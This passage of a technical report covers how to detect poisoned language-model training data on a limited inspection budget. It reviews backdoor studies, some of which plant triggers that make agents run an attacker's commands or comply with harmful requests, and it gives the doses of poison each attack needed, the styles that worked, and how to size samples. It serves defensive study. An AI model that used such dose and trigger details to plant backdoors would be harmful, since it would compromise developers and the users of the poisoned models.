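# Detecting Training Data Tampering on a Limited Inspection Budget

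## What training data tampering is and why not everything can be inspected

Training data tampering means deliberately adding to or altering the data an AI model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Security researchers call it data poisoning, or just poisoning. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because they learn their behaviour from data instead of being programmed line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model reproduces the patterns in a very large body of text, so anyone who can add text to that body can try to teach the model a pattern of their own.

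Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which users tend to notice. Backdoors are harder to spot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model do something the attacker chose when its input contains a particular pattern. This pattern, called the trigger, is often a word or short phrase. The model behaves normally on inputs that don't contain it.

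*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open-source model, from a half-way point and mixed poisoned samples into the ordinary text. Afterwards the model wrote English as before, but switched to German when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted, which here was to switch to German. The researchers also checked that the model stayed in English when the prompt contained no trigger or only a phrase resembling it. Several of the poisoned models switched almost every time they saw the real trigger and stayed in English otherwise.

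A developer could test such a model on thousands of everyday prompts and see nothing odd, because the German appears only after a phrase the developer does not know. This is a reason to check the training data as well as the finished model.

### Where the data comes in, and who could tamper with it

Language models are trained in stages, on datasets that differ enormously in size. Most developers keep the details private. *What Carries Forward?*, a 2026 audit of pretraining disclosure, classed 27 of 41 model releases as open-weight, meaning outsiders get the finished model but only limited access to the material used to make it. The sizes below therefore come mostly from developers and researchers who disclose more.

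Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. Its main pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, and 76% of the tokens come from web pages. Other corpora are larger. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion tokens for an NVIDIA model, which would be about 16 billion documents at Olmo 3's average document length.

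Most of this text comes from people the developer has never dealt with. A stranger can post a page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, which can give an attacker a more direct route. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by Nicholas Carlini and others, that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

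Next, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, using examples that pair a prompt with a good response. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples, and *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) uses just over 3 million. The parts of a dataset can differ greatly in size. The Olmo recipe takes 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 69 from a small "hardcoded" set. Developers also commission examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one of them, though Souly and colleagues caution that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical web poisoning is.

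Preference data records which of several responses to the same prompt is better. Human annotators usually rank the responses, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, lists other sources, including upvotes on Reddit and judgements by other AI systems. Developers use the rankings either to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, or to adjust the language model directly. The two fine-tuning projects above used about 150,000 and 195,000 preference examples. An attacker at this stage may be able to tamper with the data just by ranking responses dishonestly, without writing any text.

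In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The fixed part of the data can be small. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) counts 17,391 distinct prompts in DAPO, a public dataset for this stage. The rest of the data is the model's own attempts, which it produces during training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers a later NVIDIA model family, reports 16 attempts per task. An outsider could tamper with the tasks or with whatever scores the attempts, whether a program or a reward model.

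Data suppliers and employees with write access can tamper with data at any stage. The code and much of the mathematical text in Olmo's training data came from collections that other groups had assembled, and poisoned data in a popular collection reaches every developer who uses it. An employee with write access can alter data after everyone else has finished checking it.

AI systems also write much of the training data now. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of those tokens synthetic, which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic pretraining datasets on law and moral scenarios, among other subjects. For Nemotron 3.5, a "teacher" model read company filings and wrote questions a financial analyst might ask. If an attacker has tampered with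 the model writing the data, or if that model has developed unwanted aims, it could produce poisoned data in bulk without any person altering the dataset.

### What it costs to read the data

The obvious defence is to read everything. The calculation below tests how practical that is for two workloads. The first is 100,000 examples, roughly the size of a small fine-tuning or preference dataset. The second is 100 million documents, close to the 104 million in a cut-down mix that Ettinger and colleagues released for cheap experiments. Documents in that mix average about 1,500 tokens, or about 1,125 words. The calculation assumes the same length for the 100,000 examples, although real ones range from a line of chat to many pages of reasoning.

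If a human reviewer reads 250 words a minute and costs $30 an hour, each item takes four and a half minutes and costs $2.25 to review. Both rates are guesses, and readers can substitute better ones.

The language model costs assume 500 tokens of instructions on top of each item, a 100-token verdict, and batch processing, which is slower but half price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written in batch mode. At the cheap end, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 before the batch discount, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance* (2026). Schiesel's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) also lists $0.10 as the lowest Claude price in October. In the last row of the table, Opus writes 5,000 tokens of analysis on each item instead of a short verdict.

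| Reader | Cost per item | 100,000 examples | 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $2.25 | $225,000 | $225 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, short verdict | $0.000125 | $12.50 | $12,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, short verdict | $0.005 | $500 | $500,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, long analysis | $0.054 | $5,400 | $5.4 million |

Human review is not feasible for the larger job because it would take 7.5 million hours, or about 4,200 reviewers working for a year. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. The reviewers would cost about eighty times as much and would cover roughly a fortieth of the pretraining mix.

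As the model rows show, a quick pass by the cheapest model over 100 million documents costs about as much as ten weeks of one human reviewer. The Olmo team has already done something on a similar scale, running a language model over the first page of each of about 156 million PDFs to find personal information. It used cheaper filters on the whole web crawl, which began at 252.6 billion documents, to remove spam, duplicates and text in other languages. However, the team built those filters for quality, and a well-written poisoned page could pass them all.

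We can therefore afford to have a machine look at everything once, but it may not recognise poison. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a guide to the available techniques, warns that sophisticated attacks can closely mimic clean data and that false positive rates (the share of clean items wrongly flagged) can be high. At this scale, even a low rate is expensive. If the cheap model wrongly flags 1% of 100 million clean documents, people have to check a million documents, at a cost of $2.25 million. At a rate of 0.1%, checking still costs $225,000, eighteen times as much as the model's pass over the data.

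Deeper methods need more computing. Influence analysis, for example, estimates how strongly each training item shaped the model's behaviour. The Alan Turing Institute says that a thorough analysis with such methods may take hours to days on datasets of millions of samples, and pretraining corpora contain billions. An inspector can therefore run light checks widely but has to choose which data to examine closely.

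### Data that changed and data that was bad from the start

Poison can get into a training run in two ways, and they call for different tools.

Suppose a developer accepts 100,000 examples on Monday, and an employee replaces 300 of them on Wednesday. Reading the examples on Monday could not have caught this, but comparing hashes can. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data. If the developer computes one on Monday and another on Thursday, the two values will differ. This check covers every item, takes very little compute and requires no understanding of the content. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models called Metis-1.6, describes a training set sealed this way, with about 805 billion tokens in 806 hashed pieces.

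Now suppose that a contractor had put the 300 poisoned examples into the batch before Monday. The fingerprint would match on Thursday and every day after, because the batch would not have changed. Only examining the content or knowing where it came from can help here. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They recommend that dataset publishers release hashes so that users can verify their downloads, which guards against hijacked domains. They say that detection "may be very difficult" when filtering a large corpus for poison.

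Whether data was changed after it was accepted or was already bad when it arrived can depend on whose acceptance counts. For example, a web page might be innocent when a publisher lists it but malicious by the time a developer downloads it. The page changed after the publisher accepted it, and the developer could detect this by checking the page against the publisher's hash. Without that hash, the developer just receives bad data.

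The developer should also freeze the dataset before drawing the sample, because a reviewer who reads a sample on Monday learns nothing about examples that someone inserts on Wednesday.

### What a guarantee means here

An inspection on a limited budget cannot show that a large dataset is free of poisoned items. With random sampling, inspectors can only say that if the dataset contains at least d poisoned items, they will find at least one with probability P. Factories have long judged shipments this way, a practice called acceptance sampling.

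The statement uses six quantities. The population size, N, is the number of items in the dataset, and the sample size, n, is the number the inspector draws at random. The sampling fraction, f, is n divided by N. The dose, d, is the number of poisoned items an attack needs, and therefore the number the inspection should be able to catch. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough. The recognition rate, s, is the chance that a reviewer or program examining a poisoned item recognizes it as poisoned. P is the detection probability.

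N depends on what the inspector counts as an item. The original DAPO dataset repeats every prompt 100 times, so it has about 1.7 million rows but only 17,391 different prompts to read.

For example, if an inspector draws 10,000 items from a dataset of 100,000, f is 10%. If reviewers recognise 80% of the poisoned items they see, each poisoned item has a 10% chance of being drawn and then an 80% chance of being recognised, or an 8% chance overall. P is therefore 8% when the dataset contains one poisoned item. P rises with d because each additional poisoned item gives the inspector another chance to find one. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot predict which items the inspector will draw.

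The chance that a dataset is clean after it passes inspection depends on both the detection probability and how likely tampering was to begin with. A detection probability of 95% therefore does not mean that a dataset which passes is 95% likely to be clean. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that someone had planted d poisoned items, and that the dataset was otherwise clean. An inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance of tampering to about 1 in 2,000. If the inspector had strong grounds for suspicion and put the chance at 1 in 2, the same result lowers it to about 1 in 21.

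The guarantee also weakens when there are fewer than d poisoned items. If an attacker can succeed with only d/2, the chance of detection falls below P, however carefully the inspector drew the sample, so the inspector has to choose d before choosing n.

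## Decide how much poison the inspection must catch

The best starting points for choosing d are experiments in which researchers poisoned models on purpose and recorded how many poisoned items it took. The number ranged from about 20 to about half a million, depending mainly on the behaviour they planted and the stage of training.

Researchers used to measure the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others that assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. If attacks needed a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main mix, 0.1% is almost 4 million documents. That is a lot for an attacker to plant, and a random sample would very easily include some of them.

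### Simple backdoors in pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested the fixed-share assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each version with three seeds (random starting points).

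The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on both. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no amounts in between.

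The researchers ran a second check with the German-switching backdoor, varying the amount of clean text so that poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Poisoned samples were less effective when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, but they expect a real attacker's samples to be too spread out for this to matter.

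### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish: it makes an AI agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned only the pretraining text. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into an agent that works by typing commands. The backdoor had to survive all three, which the gibberish backdoor did not have to do.

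When poison made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent had an attack success rate of 92.7%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. With 250, it was 0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

These percentages are the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The researchers reasoned that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Per attempt, the 92.7% becomes 50.9% and the 1.4% becomes 0.07%. Even 0.07% could be enough for a patient attacker, because an agent that met the trigger in 1,000 separate tasks resembling the test prompts would have about a 50% chance of issuing the command at least once.

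The 92.7% and 1.4% figures also come from different triggers. The 92.7% is for an ordinary-looking type of file path that could turn up in a user's own request. The 1.4% is for a rare string of characters, which averaged only 10.5% even when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus.

Hu and colleagues trained each of their 0.1% models with three seeds, but used only one seed for each model at lower doses. At the 0.1% dose, results for the 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across seeds. The five zeros at 250 documents are therefore reasonably convincing together, but none would be convincing alone.

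The documents also differed in length. In the gibberish experiments, poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The shares that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so 2,500 of their documents contained about half a million tokens. By token count, their 2,500-document run, which scored 1.4%, is the closest match to the 250-document attacks that succeeded. The two sets of results are closer than the document counts suggest, though the agent backdoor still looks much harder to plant.

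The dose an attacker needs also depends on skill. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document at the same 0.1% dose, again with the ordinary trigger and the largest agent. One style scored 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Someone may find a style that needs fewer documents than either.

### Fine-tuning needs fewer items

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make that model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered tests, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

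They then searched for formulas that fit the results. In this report's notation, the one for Llama is

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^d)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives a dose of about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

Training settings made more difference than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of a Llama run, the clean training that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, the attack needed about 100 of them.

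Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone can miss poison that takes effect when the batch is mixed with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 poisoned examples designed to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The model trained on the poison alone never answered in German when it saw the name. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts containing the name and for none of the others. Extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the poison alone for equally long still had no effect.

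They suggest that a model trained only on poison can't tell whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger, since the two always appear together. Clean examples show the task without the trigger, which settles the question. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/d + c/(a + qm))

m is the number of clean examples mixed in with the d poisoned ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for the model to link the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, L is 25%.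 The number of poisoned examples limits L, which cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/d) however much clean data there is.

The experiments also showed that the models needed a minimum dose of poison to learn the backdoor. Qwen3-8B began to learn it at about 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, needed a few thousand in a dataset of 30,000. Clarke and colleagues tested only these two language models and did no pretraining, so the effect may differ in other models or during pretraining. It is still a good reason to measure doses in the full training mixture.

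### Poison spread over several stages

An attacker, or two attackers working separately, can also poison more than one stage of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of such requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, or 90 examples, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% straight after fine-tuning.

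The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model. DPO on clean preference data removed the backdoor. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0% even when the researchers had poisoned 4% of the refusals (180 examples). But the success rate was 100% when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs. It was 92.8% when they poisoned 1.5% of the pairs and none of the refusals.

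The interaction was stronger with PPO, an older method that does use a reward model. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the larger models, but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. An auditor who looked only at fine-tuning followed by clean preference training would conclude that 180 poisoned examples were harmless and set d far too high.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived every later stage. Perhaps later training removes a backdoor when it happens to teach the opposite behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues used preference data about harmful requests, which their backdoor also concerned. Souly and colleagues taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, and about 100 such examples cut the success rate of the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. The agents' clean training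 contained nothing that contradicted the link between the trigger and the command. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't rely on later training to contain the right correction.

### Poison posted in public comments

Many documents that an attacker plants on the web never reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many would get through if an attacker posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%.

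At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. An inspector who samples the filtered dataset should base d on the 250 documents that get through, because the failed attempts aren't in that dataset.

To test what such comments could do, the researchers also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short exchanges that praised one company over a rival. An unpoisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model rated the favoured company's version of a statement as more likely 52.5% of the time. With poison at 0.001% of tokens, or roughly 10,000 comment-length insertions, that share rose to 63.7%. A hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, leaving the 1.3-billion-parameter models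 within about three points of the unpoisoned one.

### The doses side by side

The table lists the main results. Some counts and shares are converted from the researchers' figures, and a dash marks a dose they gave as a share.

| Experiment | Behaviour planted | Stage poisoned | Model size | Poisoned items | Share of data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 600M–13B | 100 | 0.00006% of tokens at 13B | Failed |
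| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 600M–13B | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens at 13B | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 600M–13B | 500 | 0.0003% of tokens at 13B | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, both triggers | Pretraining | 0.6B–4B | 250 | 0.00005%–0.0003% of tokens | 0%, one seed per run |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare trigger | Pretraining | 4B | 2,500 | 0.0005% of tokens | 1.4%, one seed |
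| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare trigger | Pretraining | 4B | 50,000 | 0.01% of tokens | 0.8%, one seed |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare trigger | Pretraining | 1.7B | 50,000 | 0.025% of tokens | 20.8%, one seed |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger | Pretraining | 4B | About 500,000 | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7%, three seeds |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | Pretraining | 1.3B | About 10,000 | 0.001% of tokens | Up 11.2 points, then 2.3 after clean fine-tuning |
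| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 | 0.05%–9% of examples | Over 80% |
| Clarke and colleagues | German for one name | Fine-tuning | 8B | 5,000 | 100% of examples | 0% |
| Clarke and colleagues | German for one name | Fine-tuning | 8B | 5,000 | 4.8% of examples | 72% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, then clean DPO | 1.7B | 180 | 4% of refusals | 0% |
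| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | DPO only | 1.7B | — | 1.5% of pairs | 92.8% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning and DPO | 1.7B | About 23, plus pairs | 0.5% of refusals, 1% of pairs | 100% |

All the agent figures count a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so they are not directly comparable with the other percentages.

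### A constant count or a constant share?

As datasets grow, d stays the same if attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples, but grows in proportion if they need a constant share. For backdoors, most of the evidence favours a constant number. Souly and colleagues found that dataset size had little or no effect on the number needed in pretraining or fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of poison could work well in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one, which makes sense if attacks need a minimum number of examples.

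The comment experiments provide another rough check. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their 709-million-parameter model was trained on eleven times as much text as their 65-million-parameter one. Poisoning 0.001% of the larger model's tokens therefore takes about as much poison as poisoning 0.01% of the smaller one's, roughly 284,000 tokens against 260,000. Before fine-tuning, these doses shifted the models' preferences by 11.1 and 9.5 points, respectively. At ten times the dose, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points. Other pairs match less well. About 520,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 11.2 points, while about 600,000 shifted the 150-million-parameter model's by 16.

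The strongest evidence that the poison's share of the training data matters comes from the agents. With the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent scored 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter agent only 0.8%. The larger agent was trained on 100 billion tokens and the smaller one on 40 billion, so the extra clean text might have diluted the poison. But the 0.6-billion-parameter agent, which was trained on the least clean text, scored just 0.6%. Three other 1.7-billion-parameter agents were trained with about ten times as many poisoned documents, and the highest score among them was only 9.4%. Each 50,000-document result comes from one seed, so chance could easily have produced this pattern.

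A share makes more sense when the worry is general damage to the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the share of poison and C and a are constants that they fit to the results. A smooth mathematical model would normally give a = 2, so that halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to rare examples that carry a lot of information, and they built a simplified model in which the exponent can be worked out exactly. It depends on how much data there is relative to the number of things to learn. In one worked case, a is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce. Halving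 the poison would then halve the damage in the first setting but reduce it by only about 29% in the second.

This theory is about overall quality, which a backdoor can leave unchanged, and Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor worked. The power law therefore gives no reason to state a backdoor dose as a share of the training data.

Overestimating the dose an attacker needs is also a much worse mistake than underestimating it. Suppose a developer with Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents plans for a dose of 0.1%, or 3.87 million documents, but the attacker needs only 250. The inspection will almost certainly miss the attack. If the developer plans for 250 and the attacker needs millions, the inspection will easily catch the attack, and the only loss is that the developer inspects more documents than necessary.

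### What nobody knows about frontier models

The largest model any of these researchers trained from scratch on poisoned text had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times as many. In a corpus that size, 250 documents like those in the gibberish experiments would make up less than 0.000002% of the tokens. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 would still be enough to poison a model trained on that much text.

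It isn't clear whether larger models favor the attacker or the defender. With the same amount of text and a 0.1% dose, the ordinary trigger's success rate in the agents rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. If that trend continues, a frontier model might need less poison. For the company preferences, though, clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

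The experiments also covered a narrow range of behaviours. Every agent backdoor linked a trigger to one fixed command. Hu and colleagues point out that a coding agent could instead insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits, and they leave open whether poisoning can plant this behaviour as durably. The table gives no dose for poisoned reinforcement learning tasks either. Sanderson and colleagues left out one common form of reinforcement learning because it scores answers by fixed rules, so it has no preference labels for an attacker to flip. That reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the tasks or the rules.

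### Choosing d

The inspector should start with the behaviour the developer fears most at the stage under inspection, and find the experiment that most resembles it. If the researchers found a dose that failed, the highest such dose is a sensible choice for d, because it lies below every dose known to work. If every dose they tried worked, d should be no more than half the lowest. The values below follow these rules where the evidence allows, but they are judgements, and new experiments could change them.

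| Behaviour feared | Stage | Evidence | Suggested d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple change in output, such as gibberish | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 failed | 100 |
| Agent issues an attacker's command | Pretraining | 2,500 worked occasionally, 250 failed | 250 |
| Switch of language or compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 20 to 90 worked | 10 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Preference data | 0.5% to 2% of pairs worked, the lowest with poisoned fine-tuning data | 100, provisionally |
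| Lower quality overall | Pretraining | Damage grows with the share | A share of N |

A developer who doesn't know which backdoor to expect should use the smallest d for the stage. An inspection designed to catch 100 poisoned items will also catch 250 or 2,500, but it requires a larger sample.

The figure for preference data is the least certain. Sanderson and colleagues tested different shares of poisoned examples in one dataset but never varied its size, so their results don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. If the share matters, 0.5% of the 150,000 preference examples in the *Alignment Pretraining* project is 750. If the number matters, the right figure is whatever 0.5% came to in Sanderson and colleagues' dataset, regardless of the size of the developer's. A value of 100 leaves some room for that possibility.

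For overall quality, a developer can choose the largest acceptable damage, Δ, and solve the power law for the poisoned share, ε, which gives ε = (Δ/C)^(1/a) and d = εN. The developer has to estimate C and a from small training runs. Both drifted with model size and training time in Halder and colleagues' experiments, so the answer will be approximate.

The inspector should also allow for repetition. Developers often train a model on their best data several times, and if a source is repeated four times, 25 poisoned documents give the model 100 exposures. Graf and colleagues shifted their models' preferences with only 40 different texts per experiment, each repeated many times, so repeated text can have an effect. Whether a repeat has as much effect as a new document is unknown, so the cautious choice is to assume it does and divide d by the number of passes. For fine-tuning data used in two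 passes, this lowers d from 10 to 5.

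## Work out how many items to sample

The inspector can calculate the sample size after choosing d and β, where β is the acceptable chance of missing every poisoned item. For a detection probability of 95%, β is 5%. The figures below assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they examine. Real reviewers miss some, so they need larger samples.

### The chance of missing everything

Suppose a dataset has 10 examples, 2 of them poisoned, and the inspector draws 3 different examples at random. The chance of missing both poisoned examples is easier to work out than the chance of finding at least one. The inspector leaves 7 of the 10 examples unread, so the first poisoned example has a 7/10 chance of being among them. If it is, 6 of the other 9 examples are also unread, so the second has a 6/9 chance of being unread too. Multiplying the two gives a 47% chance of missing both, so the chance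 of finding at least one is 53%.

The same reasoning works for a dataset of any size. With N items, d of them poisoned, and a sample of n,

chance of missing everything = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

The product has one factor for each poisoned item. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability and usually write it as C(N − d, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of samples with only clean items, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. For the tiny dataset, this gives 56/120, or 47% again.

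When d is small compared with N, every factor is almost equal to the first one, 1 − n/N. The chance of missing everything is then about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The true factors shrink slightly from first to last, so the approximation overstates the chance of a miss and gives a sample a little larger than necessary. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned items among 100,000, the approximation gives a sample of 1,192 items after rounding up, and the exact formula gives 1,190.

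### Sample sizes for different doses

The bracketed part of the approximation contains d and β but not N, so for a given dose the inspector must read the same fraction of the data regardless of the dataset's size. For the 250 documents that were enough in the gibberish experiments, the inspector must read 1.19% of the items to have a 95% chance of detection. That is about 1,190 items in a dataset of 100,000, 1.19 million in a dataset of 100 million, and 46 million in Olmo 3's main mix of 3.87 billion documents.

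The table gives the fraction for other doses and detection probabilities.

| Dose (d) | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 2.28% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 250 | 0.92% | 1.19% | 1.83% |
| 2,500 | 0.092% | 0.120% | 0.184% |
| 500,000 | 0.00046% | 0.00060% | 0.00092% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned item, the sample size n is roughly 3N/d, where N is the total number of items and d is the number poisoned, unless d is very small. For example, if 250 of 100,000 items are poisoned, there is one for every 400, so the inspector has to read about 3 × 400 = 1,200 items.

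The choice of d affects the sample size much more than the choice of detection probability does. Raising the probability from 95% to 99% makes the sample about 50% larger for most doses, while lowering d from 250 to 100 makes it 2.5 times as large.

At the earlier estimate of $2.25 per item, having people read 1.19 million documents would cost about $2.7 million and occupy 50 reviewers for a year. The long analysis by Claude Opus 5.5, at 5.4 cents per item, would cost about $64,000. At a dose of 100, the value suggested for simple backdoors in pretraining, the costs rise to $6.6 million for human reviewers and $159,000 for Claude.

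Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, but attacks on them also use fewer poisoned examples. Detecting an attack that poisoned 10 of 100,000 examples takes a sample of about 25,900, which would cost about $58,000 to have people read. The strong model could analyse all 100,000 at length for $5,400, so there is little reason to give it only a sample of a dataset this small.

Large amounts of poison are easy to catch with a random sample. The agent backdoor that worked 92.7% of the time needed about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a dataset of 100 million, they would make up 0.5%, and a random sample of about 600 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The same sample size would be enough for 5 million poisoned documents among a billion, because the size of the dataset hardly matters when the poisoned share stays the same.

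### How factories decide whether to accept a shipment

NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines the simplest kind of acceptance sampling plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The buyer rejects the shipment, or "lot", if the sample contains more than c defective items and otherwise accepts it.

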